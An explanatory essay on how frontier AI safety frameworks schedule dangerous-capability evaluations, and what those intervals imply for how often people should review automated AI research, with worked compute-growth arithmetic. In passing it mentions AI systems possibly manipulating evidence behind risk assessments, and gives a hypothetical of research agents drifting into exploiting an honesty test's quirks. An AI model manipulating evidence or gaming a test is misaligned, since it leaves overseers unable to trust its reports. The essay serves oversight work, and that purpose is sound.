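# Evaluation intervals in frontier AI safety frameworks and what they suggest about how often humans should review automated AI research

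## What evaluation intervals are and why they bear on automated research

An evaluation interval is how much progress or time an AI developer allows between rounds of testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Developers set these intervals in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test their most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and respond to the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that had proposed such frameworks. Nine of the twelve policies covered when or how often to test.

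The intervals have since become relevant to a different problem. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and the people nominally in charge have to decide how often to stop and judge where it is going. Nobody has much experience with this, but the frameworks record three years of public attempts to schedule evaluations of something that changes fast, including schedules that developers later abandoned.

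### Thresholds, tests and the gap between tests

A framework starts from capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that researchers set them by tracing the paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a field such as biology or cyberattack, then working out the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in that harm. One level in the *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. When tests suggest that a model is getting close to a level, the company draws up a response, chiefly tighter security against theft of the model and control over its use. If those measures are not ready, it holds back deployment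 or further development, or adds other protocols such as more precise tests.

A model gains ability throughout its training run, and a half-trained model could already be stolen. A single test at the end of training would be simpler than a schedule of tests, but it would miss risks that arise earlier. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) therefore committed to testing partway through training as well.

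A model's abilities also keep improving after its training run ends. Developers add post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), tools, better prompts, or software that lets the model work as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. For example, a model that cannot answer a question from memory may answer it once it has web search. Such gains can be cheap. Anthropic's first policy treated a model as having reached the next level of danger if enhancements costing less than 1% as much as its training would get it there.

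A model may also have abilities that it does not display. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. For example, testers may fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so that they do not mistake a refusal for an inability. Elicitation has no clear end point. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the running history of its policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step, although the company thought it unlikely that they had seriously underestimated the model's abilities.

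All of this takes time from people who are hard to replace. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that serious evaluations "may be very time consuming" because they would probably require fine-tuning, and it later lengthened one of its intervals because rushing led to poor elicitation. Developers save effort by running a quick check first, such as a multiple-choice test, and doing the thorough evaluation only if the quick check shows warning signs. This reduces the work in each round, but the model still changes between rounds without anyone examining it closely.

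To manage those stretches, developers needed a way to express how much a model had progressed since its last test. Effective compute is a measure of model progress that counts better algorithms as if they were extra training computation. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gives the example of combining three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient, which increases effective compute ninefold. Effective compute can't be measured directly. Anthropic proposed in 2023 to track it through model performance, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training. Google DeepMind's version relied on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

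Developers also needed their tests to trigger an alarm before a model became dangerous. The gap between the capability level that triggers the alarm and the level that is actually dangerous is called a safety buffer. For example, Anthropic's 2023 plan included tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The tasks were simpler precursors of that ability, and passing half of them was enough to trigger the alarm.

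The size of the buffer and the interval between tests depend on each other. If a model cannot cross the buffer between two tests, one of the tests will catch it before it becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind defined a "pass" to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This approach depends on accurate estimates of how wide the buffer is and how quickly the model's capabilities are improving.

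### Research that AI systems carry out

In automated AI research, AI systems choose, run and interpret much of the work, with little human involvement in each step. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system that designs and develops its own successor, but that this has not happened and is not inevitable.

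Two developers published figures on automated research in late 2026. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked at the top of the scale, where no human is involved. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). They completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of those in writing the software that serves finished models to users.

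The two headline figures are the companies' own estimates, and they measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much of its work the AI leads, while OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at tasks of a given length. Both companies say people remain involved, and an outside investigation of Anthropic by METR supports this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers still in control and AI working mostly as their assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Research programmes that AI systems largely run themselves are therefore still more a prospect than an established practice, at least at these two companies.

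People directly see only a small fraction of the work that AI agents do at Anthropic. More than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Automated monitors check every action. Mint reports that a separate system picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those cases reach a human, or one in 2,000 of the transcripts already flagged as suspicious.

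Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch both immediate threats and troubling behaviour that builds up gradually across many agents. Whether a line of research is still worth pursuing is a separate question, because an agent can behave impeccably while working on something pointless. A direction review is a scheduled occasion on which people decide whether a research programme should continue, change course or stop. The review cadence is the rule for when the next review takes place.

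There is some reason to focus limited human attention on the direction of research. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's research staff believe they are still better than AI systems at picking promising lines of work, though one of them doubted that the advantage would last long. This belief is convenient for researchers, and a survey of their opinions cannot settle whether it is true.

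### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Model evaluations and direction reviews both examine something that changes continuously, but people can do them only now and then, and each one takes skilled people's time. If the interval is too long, the examiners learn of trouble late, and if it is too short, they have no time to look properly or they do little else.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests how long a close review of a research operation can take, even for people who know what to look for. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) recounts that a small team spent 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team examined internal data on model performance, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. A direction review would differ, since METR was asking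 about the speed and risks of the research more than its merits, and a company's own staff would need less time to find their way around. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, so readers outside the company got only part of the result.

A careful review can appear long after the date it covers. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the section on automated research in the August 2026 report. The review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and was published on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe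 from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. By the time the review was published, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, going by the training dates in the Indian Express.

The main difference is that an evaluation measures what a model can do, while a direction review checks whether the work is heading in a good direction. Suppose a team of agents is trying to make a model more honest and spends a month raising its score on an honesty test. Each experiment is sound and all the code works, but partway through, the gains start to come from the model learning the quirks of the test, and the score no longer means what it did at the start. Evaluating the agents at the start and end of the month could give the same result, because their abilities need not have changed. To catch the problem, someone has to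 look at the programme as a whole and check whether the score still measures what it is meant to.

This difference weakens the comparison. Effective compute measures models on a single scale, so a developer can at least try to estimate how far a model is from a threshold and set an alarm to trigger before it gets there. Research directions have no such scale, since a programme can go wrong in many ways, some of them visible only in hindsight. It is unclear what a safety buffer would consist of when nobody has defined the danger level in advance. An evaluator can also decide beforehand what counts as a pass, whereas reviewers of a research programme may have to work out during the review what a good result would have looked like.

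Who produces the evidence also matters. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that once AI systems can automate research, they might also do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and that analysts should then consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Reviewers of an automated research programme would face a milder form of this problem from the start, because the systems under review would have chosen the experiments and written up the results, and honest mistakes in the write-up would be enough to mislead the reviewers.

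The frameworks address automated research only as a capability to watch for. METR counts it among the three threats that the policies most commonly cover, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's current threshold is met if its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the speed of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. A threshold like this helps a developer recognise when its models have become able to do the research, but it doesn't specify how often people should then review the direction of that research.

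### Three rules for timing an examination

Developers wrote these policies for models, so applying them to research programmes is an inference. It is strongest for the cost and timing of examinations and weakest where it depends on measuring how close danger is. The types of timing rule apply to research more easily than the specific numbers do. A developer can schedule the next examination after a set amount of progress, after a set period, or when something notable changes. METR's comparison quotes examples of all three, including the two later policies in the table.

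| Timing rule | The next examination is due when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of progress | the model has advanced by a set amount | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
| Calendar | a set period has passed | Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework |
| Event | something notable has changed | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 |

In practice, developers combine these rules. The Korean company Naver, for instance, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has jumped. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists elapsed time, training compute and stages of development as possible triggers for lighter tests, and lets developers choose among them.

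## Reviewing after a set amount of progress

In their first frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all timed tests by a model's progress, which they measured in effective compute.

The case for reviewing after a set amount of progress is that a model's capabilities follow the inputs to AI development more closely than they follow the calendar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists this among the assumptions behind the company's safety work. The researchers expect general capabilities to improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computation, research effort and data increase. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over time, because AI systems that speed up research could greatly increase the progress made each month. If they are right, evaluators who test after a fixed amount of progress will find a change of similar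 size each time, while those who test every six months might find a small change one year and a much larger one the next.

A progress-based schedule also adjusts to the pace of development. When development speeds up, tests become more frequent without anyone having to notice the change and rewrite the policy. When it slows down, evaluators do not spend weeks re-testing a model that has barely changed. The automatic increase in testing is especially attractive for automated research, where people worry that AI systems will speed up their own development.

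All of this depends on smooth progress. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that the company's foresight would fail just when something discontinuous happened. A jump in capability larger than the safety buffer could take a model past the dangerous level between two tests, however closely the developer spaced them. The Google DeepMind researchers accept that their assumption does not remove the need for foresight.

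### How the developers chose their multiples

Anthropic explained the purpose of its numbers most fully. In 2023, it committed to testing after every 4x increase in effective compute, to limit how far a training run could take a model past a dangerous level before anyone knew. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still 6x below that level in effective compute. Anthropic made this buffer larger than the testing interval "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place".

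That reason explains why the buffer has to exceed the interval, but not why the company chose four and six over, say, three and five. Anthropic does not show in the policy how it arrived at either number. It did expect to tighten the schedule at higher levels of danger, and suggested testing every 2x or widening the buffer.

The 6x figure was also an upper limit on a test's safety margin. If a model triggered a test's alarm and closer analysis showed that it was more than 6x short of the dangerous level, Anthropic would treat the test as too cautious and build a new one before resuming training. If the analysis showed that the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down access to it and later revise the policy, for instance to require more frequent testing.

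In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) made a looser commitment, to evaluate its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. This included evaluating them whenever effective compute increased by more than 2x or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework does not explain the choice of 2x or include a buffer expressed in compute. OpenAI planned to get advance warning by forecasting how risks would develop, because measures such as stronger security take time to prepare. The breakthrough condition covers progress that comes from a new idea, but OpenAI did not define "major".

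In the same framework, OpenAI placed fully autonomous AI research at its most severe level of risk, and gave the example of a model that could find and confirm a 2x improvement in compute efficiency by itself. One such discovery would make the next evaluation due, even without any extra computing.

Google DeepMind chose the widest interval, aiming in May 2024 to evaluate its models every time effective compute grew 6x. It also set the buffer at 6x, by promising tests that a model would pass before it came within 6x of a critical level. The company estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the common practice of enlarging a model and its training data in equal proportion, because training compute grows with the product of the two and the square root of six is about 2.4. The company gave no reason for choosing 6x.

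The longest of these intervals is three times the shortest, and none of the companies published a calculation behind its choice. The intervals are best read as judgements about how much change should prompt a review.

### From multiples to months

Whether a given interval is short enough also depends on how long a test takes. Suppose that a model falls just short of the alarm level at one test. The next test begins when effective compute has grown by the interval, k. Testing then takes t years. If training continues in the meantime and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the model advances by a further factor of g^t before the results arrive. The dangerous level lies at b times the alarm level, where b is the buffer. Testing keeps ahead of danger if

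k × g^t ≤ b

Rearranging this shows that a test can take at most log(b/k) / log(g) years. A test falls due every log(k) / log(g) years.

Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold increase as an example, which can serve as the value of g for a normal year. If the rate of progress doubled, one year would bring two normal years of growth, or an 81-fold increase. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because doubling the inputs to research may not double its results.

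| Interval | Time to reach it at 9x a year | Time to reach it at 81x a year | Stated buffer | Time left for testing at 9x a year | Time left for testing at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.8 months | 1.9 months | none stated | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |
| 4x | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 6x | 67 days | 34 days |
| 6x | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 6x | none | none |

Anthropic's numbers leave enough time for testing at both rates. Under a later version of its policy, in place by May 2025, Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and make the resulting decision within about a month of the trigger. A month of continued growth would take a model from 4x to 4.8x in a normal year and to 5.8x in a year of doubled progress. Both figures fall within the original 6x buffer, although the second leaves almost no room for delay.

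Google DeepMind's numbers leave no time for testing. A model that fell just short of the alarm level at one test could be at the critical level when the next test began, and would pass it while the evaluators worked. The schedule is safe only if training stops during the test, or if the tests raise the alarm earlier than the company promised. OpenAI stated no buffer, but the inequality implies that with a 2x interval and a month of testing, the alarm would have to sound at least 2.4x before the dangerous level at normal growth and 2.9x before it at doubled growth.

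By the same arithmetic, effective compute that grows 9x a year grows 3x in six months, which fits comfortably inside a 6x buffer. If the pace of progress doubles, to 81x a year, it grows 9x in six months, which exceeds the whole buffer even if the test takes no time. In three months, it grows 1.7x at the normal rate and 3x at the doubled rate. A fixed calendar interval that is safe today can therefore become unsafe if progress speeds up.

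The 9x figure is only an example, and Anthropic has also used a much higher one. In its 2025 policy, it estimated average growth between 2018 and early 2024 at around 35x a year, by multiplying 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for better algorithms and 3x for post-training enhancements. At that rate, a 4x increase takes 4.7 months, the 6x buffer leaves 42 days for testing, and six months amounts to 5.9x. Most of the difference between 9x and 35x comes from including post-training enhancements, without which the older estimate would be about 12x.

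Other estimates suggest 9x is on the low side. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from larger investment and 3x from better algorithms, then rounds the result down to about 10x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5x a year and that algorithms improve roughly 2x to 6x a year. Multiplying those rates gives 10x to 30x a year, so a 4x increase would take five to seven months.

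Effective compute can also grow faster during a single training run than the yearly average. Suppose a run adds effective compute at a steady pace and reaches four times the last tested model's level on day 60 and six times on day 90. Evaluators then have 30 days between the two points, less than half the time they would have at the yearly average of 9x, and a faster run would leave them even less. This is why Anthropic's commitment to test partway through a run mattered, even though the company expected half-trained models to be awkward to evaluate.

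### Knowing when a model has advanced 4x

Developers have to infer effective compute from a model's performance. They usually start with a series of baseline models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of compute. They plot these models' performance against compute, then see where a new model falls. If it performs as well as a baseline model would with four times the compute, effective compute has risen 4x. Anthropic planned to do this with a weighted mix of data relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar measure.

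The method gives a clear answer only if better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models of two designs, the transformer, which underlies today's models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the proportion of compute the transformer saved grew with scale.

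The size of an advance therefore depends on the baseline. If a company quadruples its compute and changes nothing else, its effective compute rises 4x measured against earlier transformers, but more than 4x measured against LSTMs, because the larger model also gains more from the transformer's better design. Under a rule that calls for testing every 4x, the older baseline is the more cautious choice because it makes the tests come sooner.

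The problem may be smaller in practice. Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had gone through full testing, and two recent models usually have more in common than a transformer and an LSTM. The evidence for the effect also comes from very small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the scale of modern systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates yearly efficiency gains from published models. It had too little data to check whether the gains depend on scale, so it assumes they do not. For the LLaMA 2 family, it estimates a gain of 4x a year, with a 95% interval from 1x (no gain) to 10x.

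Multiplying the gains from separately measured improvements can overstate total progress, so it is a poor substitute for measuring the improvements together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in one model, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9x, while multiplying the individual gains had predicted 21.7x. A developer using this method could believe it had passed two 4x intervals when it had passed only one. This error would lead to unnecessary tests rather than missed ones.

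Multiples also mean different things at different companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. A company can still apply its own rule to its own models, but a regulator could not assume that two companies using the same amount of training compute are equally close to danger. The study also found considerable variation among models from the same developer. A new model may therefore turn out much better or worse than its compute suggests, so the developer cannot know in advance when the next test will be due.

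### How fast effective compute is growing

A developer can wait until a model has advanced 4x and test it then, without knowing the yearly growth rate. But the developer needs that rate to know how long the test can safely take. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates of the part of growth that comes from better algorithms range from 3x to 60x a year.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls. Its figure of 60x is the top of a range, covers models from 2023 to 2025, and includes post-training. The usual estimate of 3x covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on the main training run. Matching a level other models have already reached can be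 easier than going beyond it, partly because a developer can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The higher figure may therefore overstate how fast the most advanced models are improving.

The data are also thin. An Epoch AI essay describes a comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out about a month apart. GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, and repeating that gain every month for a year would imply an improvement of more than 200 million times. That implausible figure shows how misleading comparisons over short periods can be, and review schedules depend on such comparisons. The researcher who wrote the essay, and who also led the work behind the 3x estimate, now guesses about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

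This uncertainty has a limited effect on the schedule because the timing depends on the logarithm of the growth rate. If compute triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, and algorithms improve at a rate within Epoch AI's range, effective compute grows by between 6x and 150x a year. A 4x increase then takes between 3.3 and 9.3 months, and the 6x buffer leaves between 30 and 83 days for testing. A 25-fold range in estimates of algorithmic progress therefore produces less than a threefold range in timing. A developer that planned for 30 days of testing would be covered across the whole range.

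Better measurement would still be valuable, and developers are in the best position to provide it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research with no extra computing hardware or human researchers. It focuses on the compute needed to run a finished model, since that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Tadepalli's main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of about 3 each year, based on the prices of a small set of openly available models. Combining this estimate with three others based on training gives a factor of 2.5, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. In his simulations, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether such an acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs together.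 He concludes that the most useful next step is to measure this rate in the most advanced models.

### Progress after the main training run

Effective compute works best for the main training run, when performance improves fairly predictably with scale, but it works poorly for post-training enhancements. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it had no metric for these gains and would count them in months instead. Google DeepMind had also paired its 6x rule with a period of fine-tuning, so both companies' progress-based rules always depended partly on time.

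Outsiders know little about the size of these gains because developers rarely publish how much compute they use after the main run. Anthropic's estimate of 35x includes 3x a year for these gains. The company calls that figure informal, and Epoch AI notes that it came with no reasoning. If that figure is right, six months of post-training amounts to only about 1.7x, which a 6x buffer would easily cover.

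Individual advances can be much larger than that. In one estimate collected by Epoch AI, the typical post-training innovation is equivalent to 5x to 30x more training compute. In another, early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, gained roughly 10x on tests of science and mathematics. A 10x gain exceeds both the 4x interval and the 6x buffer. If it applied to a dangerous capability, a model could go from below the alarm level to beyond the dangerous level in one step, with no test due in between. The gain is specific to problems that reasoning helps with, so other capabilities may not jump by the same amount.

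This weakness became more serious as developers relied more on post-training. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer that only counted training compute would miss such improvements. Measuring performance would catch them if the developer repeated the measurements after each significant change to a model and chose tests relevant to the danger. But the developer would then have to test the model frequently just to learn whether a review was due.

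### Why Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer

In October 2024, a year after publishing its first policy, Anthropic removed the 6x buffer. It explained in the change log that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require. To design a test that models pass exactly 6x before they become dangerous, the company would have to know how much more compute it takes to get from a model that just passes the test to a dangerous one. That is harder than measuring effective compute, because nobody has yet trained the dangerous model. Anthropic also found that such specific methods could become outdated as research progressed.

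The company kept the 4x interval as a trigger for full testing. Instead of relying on the buffer, its evaluators had to forecast informally how much better a model would perform on the same tests by the next round, and how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve. They also had to make a convincing case that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold unless post-training advanced surprisingly fast. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. When a model was only just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could allow less than a 4x increase before stronger safeguards were ready.

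This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Anthropic had simply loosened its policy. A buffer that nobody can measure looks more precise than it is, and an evaluator who must argue that a model is safe has to consider evidence that a fixed number leaves out. Requiring this argument is also more cautious, because doubt leads to stronger safeguards.

The forecasts were still a weak replacement. Anthropic described the questions behind them as open research problems and said it would try to improve the forecasts so that it could rely on them for judgements about risk, which it evidently could not yet do. The change also removed the original justification for the interval. In 2023, an outsider could compare 4x with 6x and see that there was time to test. After October 2024, the inequality had no value for b, and 4x served mainly to identify models different enough from the last one to deserve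 a full examination. Anthropic did not explain why 4x suited that purpose.

Google DeepMind has faced criticism for a similar gap. A later version of its framework no longer sets a fixed multiple, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that version a score of 10% for evaluation frequency. The company said it might test more often if rapid progress made its safety buffer inadequate. The assessors objected that it had not said what the buffer was or how it decided how often to test.

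### Applying the rule to research reviews

The inequality applies to direction reviews in that a slow review has to start earlier. For example, a direction review might take eleven weeks, as METR's investigation of Anthropic did, and have to finish before effective compute has grown 6x, though nobody has established that a 6x buffer is appropriate for research. If effective compute grew 9x a year, a review that began after a 4x increase would end at 6.4x, slightly too late. Reviewers would have to begin at 3.8x, or about every seven months. At 81x a year, they would have to begin at 2.4x, or about every 72 days, so they would need to start each 77-day review before finishing the last.

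An organisation could avoid this by pausing the programme while people review it. Growth during the review then drops out of the inequality, and even an interval as long as the buffer is safe. However, expensive computing hardware would sit idle or work on something else during the review. Shorter reviews would reduce this interruption but give reviewers less time to find problems that the agents' own reports do not mention.

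Effective compute does not measure how far a research programme has progressed. A team of agents might run thousands of experiments with the same model, and a rule based on the model's progress would never trigger a review. If the company then gave the team a much stronger model, the rule would require a review before the team had done any new work. A review at that point would be useful, because people may want to reconsider how much freedom to give more capable agents. But it would cover the agents rather than their experiments, which would still need a separate review schedule.

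## Reviewing on a fixed calendar

Under a calendar rule, the next review is due after a set period, regardless of how much has happened. Such a rule can be applied to a research programme, which has no equivalent of effective compute, because everyone involved can agree on a date. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included set periods in their first frameworks, alongside multiples of effective compute. Since February 2026, Anthropic has scheduled its main public risk assessment by date.

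### What a date makes possible

An organisation that reviews on a fixed calendar has to define what starts each interval and what counts as a completed review, but it doesn't need baseline models or an estimate of algorithmic progress. Reviewers can also set aside time months ahead, which helps when few people are qualified to do the work.

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps to a fixed calendar by counting the days between published reports, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a model has advanced 4x since its last test. Outsiders lose this check when the work stays internal, because a company can then test late without the public knowing.

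Testing by date also picks up gains that a count of training compute would miss. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes large gains between the start of 2025 and that October that came mostly without bigger training runs. The best score rose from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields. A developer that tested every three months would have run three rounds in that time.

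Under a fixed calendar, a finished model still comes due for testing. A rule that requires a new test only when training compute grows by a set multiple would never trigger one for that model, even if outsiders kept finding better ways to use it, because its training compute no longer grows.

Fixed dates also help with direction reviews because they don't depend on someone noticing a change. When work drifts gradually, there is no obvious moment to speak up. In the earlier example of agents working on a model's honesty, no single day looks unusual, but a review fixed for the end of the month would still take place. The drawback is that people who know the date can prepare for it, or put off a risky step until just afterwards.

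### Why the compute rules came with three-month clauses

In 2023, Anthropic committed to testing every three months as well as after every 4x increase in effective compute. The compute threshold covered training, and the three-month interval covered improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every 6x increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The match is weak evidence that three months is the right interval. Anthropic later noted that Google DeepMind had adopted a framework broadly similar to its own, and neither company published a calculation behind the figure.

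Anthropic's rule to test every three months was much stricter than its rule to test after a 4x increase in effective compute. Effective compute would have to grow 256x a year to increase 4x in three months, and the yearly figures Anthropic has used are 9x and 35x. Outside a fast training run, the three-month limit therefore determined when Anthropic tested, even though it was only meant to cover gains that the compute measure missed.

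When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it kept a calendar clause but lengthened the interval to six months. A later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), requires a full assessment once a model has advanced 4x or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. The company counted these methods in months because it had no metric for them, though it was researching one.

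A six-month interval therefore covers an unknown amount of progress. The schedule treats half a year of small improvements to prompts the same as half a year in which someone invents a new way of training models to reason. The longer period also changed which rule applied first. With a six-month clause, the 4x trigger comes first whenever effective compute grows faster than 16x a year. The six-month limit therefore still comes first if compute grows 9x a year, but the 4x trigger comes first if it grows 35x.

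### Three days late

The move to six months followed a missed deadline. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed its shortfalls, including that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit. The company said its teams had used the delay to refine their elicitation, which improved the results.

There were three other shortfalls. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or taking many answers to the same question and keeping the best. In one field, the evaluators had not designed their tests to establish the 6x buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. They had also replaced the placeholder tasks in the autonomy tests with ones they considered better without updating the policy, though its wording could be read as requiring an update.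 Anthropic judged all four shortfalls to pose minimal risk.

Anthropic then changed both the length of the interval and its ambiguous definition. According to the change log, which also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it lengthened the interval partly because the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic concluded from the year that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

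A three-day delay does not by itself justify lengthening the interval by three months. Anthropic could have kept the old interval and allowed a week's grace. The longer interval makes sense only if three months was too short for good testing, and the evidence for that is mixed. Refining elicitation takes time, and the evaluators evidently found a use for three extra days. But asking a model to reason step by step takes little effort, so leaving this out of some tests may have been as much an oversight as a result of haste. Anthropic responded by starting to track such gaps systematically, which would have helped at any interval.

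The case shows that one company, Anthropic, found three months tight for the tests it was running. The precise deadline was also useful, because a vaguer promise to test regularly would have given Anthropic nothing to report. But the case can't show that six months led to better tests, because Anthropic wrote the account itself, stood to gain from a lighter schedule and offered no comparison group. A fair comparison would give two teams the same model and tests, allow one team twice as long, and measure how much more of the model's ability that team elicited.

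Direction reviews could face the same trade-off. A team that has to review the research every month may repeat last month's procedure because it has no time to develop a better one. If the agents' methods are changing quickly, the team could soon be checking the wrong things.

### Risk Reports every three to six months

Anthropic moved to a different kind of scheduled assessment in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* committed the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it had released a new model. The six-month limit is the main constraint, since few people would object to an early report.

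Risk Reports cover more than model evaluations do. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), assessed the company's activities as a whole, including its security, its safeguards and the models it runs only internally. The policy requires a report to cover any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

If Anthropic began using a riskier model internally between reports, it must also explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This is one of the closest things in the frameworks to a direction review, because executives have to revisit past choices on a schedule. But the review is still about risk, so a company could pass it while pursuing research of no value.

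Until July 2026, Anthropic's reports had to cover the models in public use on the day they came out. Under version 3.4, adopted that month, a report can describe the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic wanted the reports to be thorough and to stay applicable for several months, and it expected this to be easier if staff did not have to add very recent developments at short notice. In 2024, it had responded to a similar concern about haste by moving the deadline, but this time it left the deadline unchanged.

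| Risk Report | Published | Describes Anthropic as of | Days since the previous report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2026 | the day of publication | none |
| Second | 14 August 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 171 |
| Third | due by 14 February 2027 | up to 30 days before publication | 184 at most |

Anthropic met its first six-month deadline ten days early. The first report is assigned the policy's date here because the policy already linked to it. The dates for the second report come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and they show that Anthropic used all 30 days of the new allowance the first time it could. Two reports give only one interval, so it is too early to say how reliably the company will keep to this schedule.

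The allowance also means that the public may wait longer to learn of a change. Anything that happened at Anthropic on 16 July 2026 came just too late for the second report. If the company publishes the third on the last permitted day, readers might not learn of it for seven months. Under the February rule, the longest wait was six months. thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic does publish separate updates on some models between reports, such as the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out six weeks after the first report.

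Outside reviews take longer still. Anthropic's policy is to ask external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published its review on 8 May, 73 days after the report came out. METR also issued an updated version of the review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

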